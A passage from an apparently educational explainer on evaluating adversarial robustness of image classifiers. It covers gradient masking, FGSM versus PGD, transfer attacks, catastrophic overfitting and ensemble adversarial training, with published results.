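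The warning won't appear if the evaluator attacks only the images that the network already classifies correctly. The reported accuracy will then be at most 90.3%, and the row will look excellent rather than suspicious. Some masked models also stay below their clean score without this adjustment. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* includes a network trained on FGSM examples at 8/255 that scored 78.0% on clean images, 73.0% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. Another network, trained at 16/255, scored 71.0% on clean images, and its accuracy rose with the size of the allowed perturbation, from 77.0% under FGSM at 8/255 to 88.5% at 16/255. PGD also reduced its accuracy to 0.0%.

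### PGD far stronger than FGSM

The FGSM-trained network in the table has 95.1% accuracy under FGSM but 0.0% under seven-step PGD. Only a value of zero gives the exact robust accuracy, because the true figure can't be any lower. The FGSM cell therefore overstated robust accuracy by 95.1 points.

The network's gradients clearly aren't useless, since PGD relies on them alone and did slightly better here than against the undefended network, which kept 3.5% accuracy. The gradient at the original image is a poor predictor of the loss 8 units away, where FGSM lands, but a good enough one over the next 2 units, which is PGD's step size here. So it makes little sense to say that a model masks its gradients without naming the attack. This network masks them from FGSM but not from PGD, while a classifier that rounds its input pixels masks them from both.

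A wide gap between FGSM and PGD doesn't by itself show that a defence caused masking. The undefended network has one as well, from 32.7% to 3.5%, because FGSM is a weak attack on any loss that curves a lot. It helps to ask how much of PGD's damage FGSM manages to do:

$$\frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under FGSM}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under PGD}}$$

With 20-step PGD, this ratio is 68% for the naturally trained network, 75% for the PGD-trained one and −5% for the FGSM-trained one. For a narrower network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the same three ways, the ratios are 71%, 78% and −4%. The ratio is only a rule of thumb, and it means nothing if PGD has failed too.

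Gradient masking can go unnoticed in a matrix without a PGD column. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) trained networks on 100 of the ImageNet classes. The FGSM-trained network scored 40.51% under FGSM and 77.10% on clean images, while the PGD-trained network scored 40.50% and 68.18%. The FGSM-trained network looks better on those two columns, but under 20-step PGD it scored 2.84%, compared with 33.72% for the PGD-trained network.

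### The expected order

In the PGD-trained row, accuracy falls from clean images to FGSM, and again under 7 and then 20 steps of PGD. This order is expected if the gradients are useful, because each extra step lets the attack correct its course. The Carlini-Wagner loss gives 46.8%, close to the 20-step figure, which suggests that cross-entropy isn't weakening PGD. Extra steps should also bring diminishing returns, as they did in a similar PGD-trained network that *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (2019) uses as a baseline. Its accuracy was 45.1% after 10 steps, 44.9% after 20, and 44.8% after both 40 and 100.

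The random-step column also fits. If the loss is close to linear with gradient $g$, a random step of size $\alpha$ doesn't change the loss on average and leaves only $\varepsilon - \alpha$ for the step along the gradient. The loss then rises by about $(\varepsilon - \alpha)\lVert g \rVert_1$ instead of $\varepsilon\lVert g \rVert_1$, so the random step should weaken FGSM. It does for the PGD-trained network, where accuracy rises from 56.1% to 60.3%. For the undefended network, the random step strengthens FGSM and accuracy falls from 32.7% to 25.1%, presumably because the gradient at the original image is less reliable than the gradient at a nearby point.

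This does not prove that 45.8% is close to the true robust accuracy. All of these attacks follow the same network's gradients, so a defence that misled them all to a similar degree could produce the same sequence. A better reason to trust PGD training is that many people have tried to break it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe adversarial training as one of the few approaches that nobody had defeated by then.

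Two attacks with nearly equal cells can also succeed on different images, as in the ten-image example, though the overlap may be large in practice. *SDM* (2026), which proposes a new gradient attack, compares PGD with the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, using 500 iterations of each. Both attacks succeeded on 54.71% of the images, only PGD on another 1.84%, and only Carlini-Wagner on another 1.57%. An attacker using both would therefore succeed on 58.12% of the images, compared with 56.55% using PGD alone.

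### Carlini-Wagner far stronger than PGD

Mądry and colleagues don't give Carlini-Wagner results for their naturally trained and FGSM-trained networks, but Vivek and Babu report them for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with the same budget and 20 steps of PGD. They also ran the original $\ell_2$ attack, which succeeded on every test image for these three networks. The last column therefore gives the average length of the change to the image, and a larger number is better for the defender.

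| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, Carlini-Wagner loss | Original Carlini-Wagner, mean $\ell_2$ change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 94.75% | 28.16% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.12 |
| FGSM | 94.04% | 98.54% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.10 |
| PGD | 86.30% | 53.96% | 47.92% | 48.01% | 0.88 |

The FGSM-trained row repeats the earlier pattern, with accuracy higher under FGSM than on clean images and close to zero under PGD. The last column shows that FGSM training didn't move the decision boundary away from the images, and may have brought it slightly closer. Changing PGD's loss makes no real difference in any row, so the choice of loss has little to do with this kind of masking.

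The feature-scattering defence has a very different row. The defender alters the training images, without using their labels, to shift the network's internal features across a whole batch. On CIFAR-10, the network scored 78.4% under FGSM, 70.5% under 20-step PGD and 62.4% under the same PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss. The PGD-trained baseline scored 44.9% and 45.7% under the last two attacks. The gap between the losses was wider on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With 100 steps, feature scattering scored 46.2% under cross-entropy and 30.6% under the Carlini-Wagner loss.

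The original feature-scattering paper compared defences within each column, where feature scattering scored well above the others, and concluded that it was much more robust. Comparing the columns within feature scattering's row would have given more reason for doubt. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* later tested a published feature-scattering model and found 67.5% accuracy under PGD and 39.0% under AutoAttack. The accuracies in that paper are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test set of about 200 images, but a 28.5-point gap is too large to be noise.

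If the Carlini-Wagner loss does much better than cross-entropy in an otherwise identical attack, the cross-entropy gradient is a poor guide for attacking that model. One possible cause is extreme confidence. A simple test for this is to divide the logits by a constant, as Carlini and Wagner did with distilled networks. When Croce and Hein did this to a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, whose cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, PGD became far more effective. Confidence is a less likely explanation for models trained with feature scattering, because their training used strong label smoothing, which discourages a network from giving one class nearly all the probability. The cross-entropy gradient may instead be spread across all the rival classes when it should be focused on the nearest one.

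Small gaps between PGD and Carlini-Wagner accuracy are common. Across 43 defended models, Croce and Hein found an average accuracy of 54.84% under PGD with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the Carlini-Wagner loss, although some of those models masked their gradients, which will have widened the gap. A tie doesn't rule out masking, because rescaling the logits far enough can also mask gradients from the Carlini-Wagner loss. On one model, that loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than AutoAttack's logit-ratio loss did.

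### FGSM stronger than PGD

FGSM is PGD with a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image. PGD with more steps and sensible settings should therefore do at least about as well. If FGSM leaves clearly lower accuracy than PGD in a white-box test, PGD has probably failed to work properly. Possible causes are its settings, an error in its code, or gradients that vanish at the points it visits.

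*Busting the Paper Ballot* reports that FGSM, at the 255/255 budget, reduced one of the ResNet-20 networks to 0% accuracy, while PGD, APGD and a version with momentum, all using cross-entropy, did not. The PGD result is therefore not evidence of robustness.

### Transfer stronger than white-box

A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, including training another network and transferring attacks from it, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best transfer attack. If an attack run directly on the target succeeds less often than the same attack run on a different network and transferred to the target, the direct attack is making poor use of the target's gradients.

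Mądry and colleagues also ran FGSM on separately trained wide networks and tried the results on the original three:

| Target's training | FGSM on the target itself | FGSM on a naturally trained source | FGSM on an FGSM-trained source | FGSM on a PGD-trained source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 32.7% | 21.3% | 75.8% | 80.6% |
| FGSM | 95.1% | 53.7% | 92.2% | 72.8% |
| PGD | 56.1% | 85.6% | 86.2% | 67.0% |

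FGSM examples from a naturally trained source cut the FGSM-trained network's accuracy to 53.7%, while its own FGSM examples left it at 95.1%. The difference means that for at least 41.4% of the images (4,140), an adversarial example exists within the budget that FGSM failed to find using the target's own gradient. This is direct evidence of masking, and it doesn't depend on PGD. Papernot and colleagues used the same reasoning against the distilled digit classifier. For the PGD-trained network, attacks using its own gradients are the strongest, as is normal.

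Results depend on the source network as well as the target. FGSM examples from an FGSM-trained source are weak against every target, leaving even the undefended network at 75.8% accuracy. This is further evidence that the problem is the direction of the FGSM-trained network's gradient. 7-step PGD examples from the same kind of source reduced the FGSM-trained target to 0.0%. An evaluator who made FGSM examples only on FGSM-trained sources would have seen 92.2% and probably missed the problem. Examples from naturally trained sources have almost no effect on the PGD-trained network, whose clean accuracy is 87.3%. It is therefore worth trying several sources and keeping the lowest figure for each row.

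In transfer columns, PGD doesn't reliably lower accuracy more than FGSM does. With examples made on a naturally trained network, the FGSM-trained network's accuracy was 53.7% under FGSM and 56.5% under 7-step PGD. This order would suggest a faulty PGD in a white-box test, but it doesn't here, because more steps can fit an example too closely to the source network.

The undefended network in the first row of the table does worse on a copy's FGSM examples (21.3%) than on its own (32.7%). The same happens with 7-step PGD (0.0% and 4.1%). The narrower undefended network shows the normal order under FGSM, with 32.9% on a copy's examples and 27.5% on its own. Since a modest reversal can occur in a network with no defence, a gap of about ten points is not enough to diagnose gradient masking, though a gap of 41 points is much stronger evidence.

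The absence of a reversal is even weaker evidence. On MNIST, Vivek and Babu's FGSM-trained network scored 85.86% under its own FGSM examples and at least 90.12% under FGSM examples from two other networks, which is the order expected without gradient masking. PGD still reduced its accuracy to 3.95%.

Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, report a CIFAR-10 case where a gradient-free attack exposed a weakness that transfer attacks missed. The defence, ADP, is an ensemble of networks trained to make diverse predictions. Its accuracy was 56.0% under FGSM and 12.2% under BIM, which is roughly PGD without the random start. Under transferred BIM examples, its accuracy was 71.4%. Those examples came from a network trained with TRADES, a relative of PGD training, and were also weak against undefended networks. One undefended network kept 70.3% accuracy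 against them, although white-box BIM had reduced it to 0.0%. NATTACK, which uses only the target's outputs, reduced ADP's accuracy to 2.4%. Against a PGD-trained network, NATTACK and BIM left almost the same accuracy, 48.6% and 48.3%, so NATTACK isn't simply the stronger attack everywhere. ADP's gradients were probably still misleading BIM on some of the images.

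## Why can a model trained on FGSM examples resist FGSM and still fall to PGD?

The FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. Its training had measured the loss for each image only at the point FGSM produces. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues argue that a network can make this loss small in two very different ways.

Write $x_F$ for the image that FGSM returns and $M(\theta, x, y)$, as before, for the highest loss within the budget. In one solution,

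$$L(\theta, x_F, y) \approx M(\theta, x, y) \approx 0$$

so no allowed perturbation causes a high loss, and the network is robust. In the other,

$$L(\theta, x_F, y) \ll M(\theta, x, y)$$

In what Tramèr and colleagues call a degenerate minimum, the loss is high somewhere within the budget, but it curves so sharply near the image that a single step along the slope misses the high region. FGSM training minimises only the loss on FGSM examples, so its objective doesn't favour the robust solution over this one. Tramèr and colleagues compare the result to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers didn't intend.

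The argument assumes a network flexible enough to bend its loss in this way. It shows that the degenerate solution exists, but not that training will find it. The weight update doesn't directly push the network towards that solution, because it holds the attacked image fixed and only lowers the loss at that image. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks end up in the degenerate solution.

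### A one-dimensional example

Take a classifier with two classes whose input is a single number between −1 and 1. The clean input is 0 and the budget is 1, so the attacker may choose any point in the interval. The loss for the true class has these values, joined by straight lines:

| Input | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

With two classes, a cross-entropy loss above $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ means the predicted label is wrong. The classifier is therefore wrong between −1 and about −0.30, which is 35% of the interval, and right everywhere else.

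The loss rises to the right on both sides of 0, so FGSM steps to +1. The loss there is 0.05, half its value at the clean input, so the attack has made the classifier more confident in the right answer. FGSM training on this input would have almost no error to correct, and it would never include the point at the other end, where the loss is 3.0.

PGD with a step size of 0.1 moves from 0 to 0.1. The loss falls beyond that point, so the attack moves back and forth around the small peak, however many steps it takes. The highest loss it reaches is 0.20, where the true class still has a probability of 82%.

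PGD can succeed from a random start. The loss rises to the left everywhere below −0.1, so PGD reaches −1 from any starting point there. These points span a length of 0.9 in an interval of length 2, so a uniform random start succeeds with probability 0.45. With five independent starts, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.55^5 \approx 0.95$.

Most FGSM-trained image networks are easier for PGD to attack than this example, because the high loss lies between the image and the point where FGSM lands. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained a network on FGSM examples of a fixed size, such as 8/255, and then varied the size of the FGSM step at test time. Accuracy stayed high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply for a step of 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting. FGSM at the full budget jumps over the high-loss region, while PGD takes small steps and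 can stop inside it.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found the same thing in the perturbations PGD produces. PGD pushed most pixel changes close to the allowed limit when attacking a robust network, but more of the changes were smaller when the network had overfitted to FGSM.

### The evidence from ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had already noticed in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that training with a fixed $\varepsilon$ made networks robust only to that value. They recommended drawing a new $\varepsilon$ for each training image, and trained Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this way. Their attack, Step-LL, takes one step to lower the loss for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

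With a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, training with varied step sizes raised accuracy under Step-LL from 29.5% to 73.9%. Under an iterative version of the attack, the trained network scored 1.5% and an undefended one 0.7%, so the training had not made the network robust.

Tramèr and colleagues examined this network on 1,000 test images and compared it with an undefended Inception v3:

| Measurement | Undefended | Trained on Step-LL |
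|---|---|---|
| Approximation ratio of Step-LL | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity of single-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average gradient norm | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The approximation ratio compares the loss that the single step reaches with the maximum loss within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that maximum with an iterative attack, so the true ratios may be even lower. The single step was not very effective against the undefended network, and training made it much less effective. In a second architecture, Inception-ResNet v2, the ratio fell from 17% to 8%.

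A cosine similarity of 1 means that two perturbations point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. After training, the single-step perturbation was almost at right angles to the multi-step one. The explanation for defensive distillation, that the gradients had nearly vanished, doesn't apply here because the gradient norm is larger than before training. The gradient instead points in a direction that doesn't help the attacker.

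Tramèr and colleagues then made Step-LL examples on each of five networks and tested them on all five. The following table shows accuracies, converted from the error rates they report. "Defended" means trained on Step-LL, and the budget is 16/256.

| Target | Made on Inception v4 | Made on Inception v3 | Made on defended v3 | Made on Inception-ResNet v2 | Made on defended Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
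| Inception v4 | 39.8% | 60.8% | 68.9% | 63.4% | 69.1% |
| Inception v3 | 56.2% | 30.4% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 64.9% |
| Defended v3 | 63.7% | 64.4% | 73.4% | 64.8% | 64.1% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 62.0% | 62.0% | 69.2% | 49.3% | 68.1% |
| Defended Inception-ResNet v2 | 69.0% | 69.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 78.6% |

Each undefended network scores lowest on examples made with its own gradients, by 13 to 26 points. Both defended networks score higher on their own examples than on most or all of those made with other networks. The defended v3 scores 73.4% on its own examples and 63.7% on those from Inception v4. A reversal of about ten points isn't enough on its own to show gradient masking, since an undefended CIFAR-10 network showed one too, but it is consistent with the direct measurements of the gradient.

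In the columns for the defended sources, the examples are weak even against undefended networks, which score 5 to 9 points higher on them than on examples from other undefended networks. So training changed the defended network's gradient in a way that makes the attack produce poor perturbations. If the network had only learned to recognise Step-LL perturbations, they should still fool a network that had never seen any. Examples transfer because the losses of different networks tend to rise in similar directions. The sharp curvature around an image is probably peculiar to the defended network, so a step that follows it has little effect on other networks.

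Weak transfer to undefended networks isn't enough to diagnose masking, though. FGSM examples made from a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network also had little effect on an undefended one, even though the PGD-trained network's own gradients worked well for attacking it.

Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many mutually perpendicular adversarial perturbations they could find around an image by following the gradient. On the defended v3, at budgets of 10 or more (out of 256), they found none for about 80% of images and at least 90 for most of the others. So the masking varies greatly between images, which an average over a test set can hide.

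### Label leaking

Label leaking, which is unrelated to curvature, can also raise accuracy on FGSM examples above accuracy on clean images. It occurs when a network infers the true label from the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues, who discovered the effect, believe networks can learn to do this because a single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way.

A label has leaked for a given image if the network correctly classifies the adversarial version made with the true label but misclassifies the one made without it. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network trained on FGSM examples scored 76.6% on clean images and between 86.2% and 88.7% under FGSM, depending on the perturbation budget. With Step-LL for both training and testing, accuracy stayed below the clean score. The effect also disappeared with an iterative attack, presumably because its output is less predictable.

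Label leaking can be too rare to notice. Kurakin and colleagues found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images in an older FGSM-trained MNIST classifier, far too few to raise accuracy under attack above the clean score.

They also isolated the role of the label by training one network on ordinary FGSM and another on a version that uses the network's predicted label instead of the true one. Tested with ordinary FGSM at a budget of 8, the first scored 85.3% and the second 40.9%, barely above the 37.9% of an undefended network. For any given network, the two attacks produce identical images whenever the prediction is right. The gap must therefore come from the images that the network got wrong during training, where only the ordinary attack used the true label.

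An FGSM perturbation can fail because it leaks the true label, which helps the model classify the image, or because the loss is so curved that following the gradient at the image leads to a point where the loss is low. An evaluator can tell these apart by generating the attack without the true label, which removes any leak but leaves the curvature unchanged. The defended v3 network had degenerate gradients even though Step-LL never uses the true label.

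However, accuracy above the clean score doesn't always come from a leak. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same pattern with attacks that used no true labels, and finds that a short step along the gradient's sign sometimes lowered the loss. In the one-dimensional example, the loss also falls, from 0.10 at the clean input to 0.05 where FGSM lands. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) also found that networks trained on single steps towards the least likely class were more accurate under FGSM than on clean inputs. Kurakin and colleagues' explanation probably accounts for part of the effect, and curvature for the rest.

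### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training often makes a network fairly robust before it masks the network's gradients. Wong and colleagues noticed that accuracy under PGD can climb for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then drop to zero within one or two. They named this catastrophic overfitting. It differs from robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images declines gradually as training continues.

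In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked accuracy under both attacks during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, PGD's average loss had never been more than 5% higher than FGSM's, so FGSM's single step had approximated PGD very well.

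They also measured gradient alignment, which is the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\big]$$

If the loss is linear within the perturbation budget, this value equals 1 and FGSM finds the true maximum. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch of the collapse, because the network had moved from near the robust solution to the degenerate one.

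Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, so even a tiny random change to the image altered the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

### Random starts and smaller steps

Wong and colleagues showed that small changes to FGSM training can prevent the collapse. They tested the following CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts:

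| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| 7-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Training with FGSM took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD, which is a strong incentive to make FGSM training work. Wong and colleagues also calculated exact robust accuracy, which doesn't depend on any attack, for small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.1. It was 96.8% after FGSM training with a random start and 96.7% after PGD training, so single-step training can produce a robust model.

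It is less clear why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggest that training examples need to span the whole budget. Plain FGSM training examples contain no pixel changes of intermediate size.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples after pushing every pixel change to the limit of the budget. The network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so pixel changes smaller than the limit weren't necessary. They argue that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and the loss is closer to linear over shorter distances. At 8/255, a random start followed by a step of 10/255 gives a perturbation about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Training with the plain 7/255 step and stopping early gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with a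 plain step of 8/255.

The random start raised the largest budget at which FGSM training succeeded from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 the network again ended with 0% robust accuracy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore added GradAlign, a penalty for low gradient alignment. It prevented this collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training.

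Teymourian and colleagues return to the idea that variety matters. Their method, SORA, draws each pixel's step size at random between zero and a maximum, and lowers the maximum when the loss becomes less linear. They report that SORA prevents the collapse on every dataset and architecture they tried, with the same settings. This doesn't refute Andriushchenko and Flammarion, because drawing step sizes below a maximum also makes the average step shorter. The experiment with PGD examples showed only that a multi-step attack can do without intermediate changes, so a single-step attack may still benefit from them.

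### What happens to the weights

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. When Pan used a running average of the weights instead, accuracy under PGD stayed at 44% to 46% throughout.

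Pan moved the weights in a straight line from the averaged values to the collapsed ones, recomputing the FGSM examples at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level throughout, but robustness to PGD fell by 69% to 77%. This is close to what Tramèr and colleagues had predicted, that there would be two solutions with almost the same FGSM training loss, only one of them robust. Pan concludes that the weights drift from the robust solution to the other because the training loss does almost nothing to bring them back.

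There is some warning before the collapse, but only over a few hundred batches. In Pan's runs, the cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. Teymourian and colleagues use a signal that takes less computation. It compares two gradients that training already computes, one at the attack's starting point and one at the finished example. In one run, this signal began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

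Training images can also give an early sign of the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few adversarial examples with a lower loss than the original image appear beforehand, and proposes a penalty to suppress them. In the benchmark results that Pan reproduces, a version of this method averaged 8.74% on the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, with a standard deviation of 11.65 points between runs, which suggests that some runs still collapsed.

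An evaluator who checks for the collapse with a weak version of PGD may miss it. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while accuracy under ten steps collapsed. Wong and colleagues had recommended checking one batch per epoch with five steps, which worked for them but leaves less margin for error than it appears to.

Pan's own remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. It is used with a single-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four did with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, compared with 50.49% for PGD training with weight averaging. Because there were only four runs, the true collapse rate with the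 reset could still be as high as 53%, by Pan's calculation. The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too. In one collapsed run, held-out PGD accuracy stayed high, so the check would not have triggered a reset.

Other recent papers describe the collapse in terms of what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost entirely stops using features shared between classes when the collapse occurs, although this could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) groups the collapse with backdoor attacks, which train a network to respond to a hidden trigger in the input. If the FGSM perturbation acts as a trigger for the right answer, the collapse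 is much like label leaking.

### Ensemble adversarial training

A network can reach the degenerate solution because its own weights determine the examples it trains on. Tramèr and colleagues tried to prevent this with ensemble adversarial training. They trained several ordinary networks and froze them. For each batch, they made the adversarial examples using either the network in training or one of the frozen ones. The network in training can't make a frozen network's gradients less useful, so it has to learn to classify at least those examples correctly.

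They tested three versions of Inception-ResNet v2 on ImageNet with a budget of 16/256. The last column gives accuracy under the most damaging of 20 attacks transferred from networks that were not used in training, again converted from error rates.

| Training | Clean | Step-LL on the network itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| Step-LL on itself | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
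| Ensemble | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

Ensemble training lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on the network's own Step-LL examples but raised it by 7.5 points under transferred attacks. It also reduced the masking, raising the approximation ratio from 8% to 14%. Neither defence withstood white-box iterative attacks. Tramèr and colleagues aimed mainly at black-box robustness, and their network came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition that used transferred attacks.

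They also proved a guarantee for future transfer attacks, provided those attacks aren't much stronger on average than the ones used in training. That condition was the weak point, because other researchers soon found ways to make adversarial examples transfer better, such as adding momentum to the attack or randomly altering the image at each step. In a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues report that the best such attack cut their most robust network's accuracy to 22%. By then, they write, researchers had scaled multi-step adversarial training to ImageNet, with results that superseded their own.

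## Can training on multi-step attacks also mask gradients?

FGSM training can fail because a network learns to mislead a single-step attack. Misleading PGD should be much harder, and Mądry and colleagues expected a network that resists PGD to withstand "a wide range of attacks that encompasses all current approaches". But researchers have since found several networks that became hard for PGD to attack without becoming robust.

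### Threshold filters on MNIST

Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3, then also attacked it with $\ell_2$ PGD. They reported quite good accuracy even at an $\ell_2$ budget of 4.5, which allows changes large enough to confuse a person. Other researchers later found that attacks that don't use gradients did far better than PGD against this network in the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms.

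Tramèr and Boneh trained their own copy of the network and attacked 1,000 test images with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2. The Boundary Attack in the table uses only the network's predicted labels. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network still classifies it correctly under all three attacks.

| Training | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Boundary Attack | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 11.0% | 10.4% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
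| $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 78.1% | 78.4% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| $\ell_2$ attacks | 74.7% | 74.5% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| Worst of $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks | 75.7% | 71.8% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

The Boundary Attack is weaker than PGD against the undefended network and the $\ell_2$-trained one, but it reduces the $\ell_\infty$-trained network's accuracy by 64 points more than PGD does. That network's $\ell_2$ robustness is therefore at most 11.3%, hardly better than no defence. When the attacks are $\ell_\infty$-bounded, PGD is stronger, as usual, leaving 91.1% accuracy compared with 98.5% under a gradient-free attack, so the network masks its gradients only in norms it wasn't trained on.

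The cause lies in the network's first layer. Mądry and colleagues found that it used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter multiplies a pixel value $x$ by a constant $\alpha$, subtracts another constant $\beta$, and replaces any negative result with zero:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta) = \max(\alpha x - \beta,\ 0), \qquad \frac{dz}{dx} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x < \beta/\alpha \\ \alpha & \text{if } x > \beta/\alpha \end{cases}$$

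Tramèr and Boneh found filter thresholds $\beta/\alpha$ of about 0.3 and 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are either 0 (black) or 1 (white). An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most, so the filter's output stays at zero. It can lower a white pixel to 0.7 at most, which doesn't switch any filter off. The network really is insensitive to these background changes, and PGD optimizes a smooth loss.

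An $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget of 2 can turn four black pixels completely white, since $\sqrt{4} = 2$, and an $\ell_1$ attacker with a budget of 10 can do this to ten. These changes cross both thresholds, but the attacker has to know which pixels to choose. The gradient doesn't show this, because the derivative of the threshold filters is zero at every black pixel. If PGD spread an $\ell_2$ change of length 2 evenly over all 784 pixels, each would move by only 0.07, and no black pixel would get near 0.3.

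An earlier explanation was that adversarial training had made the gradients very small. Tramèr and Boneh object that this does not explain why gradient attacks work so well in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The thresholds explain both results, but they don't make a network robust on their own. When Mądry and colleagues built the features they had observed into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

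### Training against three norms

It is a little unfair to blame $\ell_\infty$ training for poor $\ell_2$ robustness, because that training doesn't target $\ell_2$ attacks. Tramèr and Boneh therefore ran a harder test. For each training image, they used gradient attacks to make $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ adversarial examples, then trained on the one with the highest loss.

The resulting network is in the last row of the table. It learned thresholds again, and its $\ell_2$ accuracy was 75.7% under PGD but 56.0% once the other attacks were included. Its accuracy against attacks in all three norms was 52.4%. The paper's introduction attributes that figure to gradient-free attacks, but the figure also reflects images that gradient attacks broke. Networks trained for one norm at a time reached 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% in their own norms, so 71.8% would have been possible across all three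 if robustness in one norm did not reduce robustness in the others.

Masking explains only part of the shortfall. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, in a simple statistical model, robustness to $\ell_\infty$ changes conflicts with robustness to $\ell_1$ changes. They also saw a loss on CIFAR-10, where a network trained on both norms kept 61.1% accuracy instead of a possible 66.2%. That loss was probably a real trade-off rather than masking, because the gradient-free $\ell_1$ attack was weaker than the gradient attacks, leaving accuracy about 20 points higher.

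The result for the network trained only on $\ell_2$ attacks is more surprising. Its loss under $\ell_2$ PGD is higher than that of the $\ell_\infty$-trained network, whose loss is lower because it masks its gradients. The $\ell_2$-trained network could therefore have reached a lower training loss by learning thresholds, but it didn't learn them, and it held up much better under other attacks. Adding $\ell_\infty$ attacks to the training encourages the network to learn thresholds, which also mask its gradients.

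A multi-step attack in a single norm can also be too predictable. Tramèr and Boneh's $\ell_1$ attack changes only the pixels with the largest gradients at each step. When they kept the proportion of pixels fixed throughout training, the network overfitted to the attack and was not robust in general. They solved this by choosing the proportion at random for each attack.

### Logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing changes the training objective. Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed it in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) and claimed the best accuracy to date under both white-box and black-box attacks. The method uses PGD to find a perturbation $\delta^*$ and then minimises

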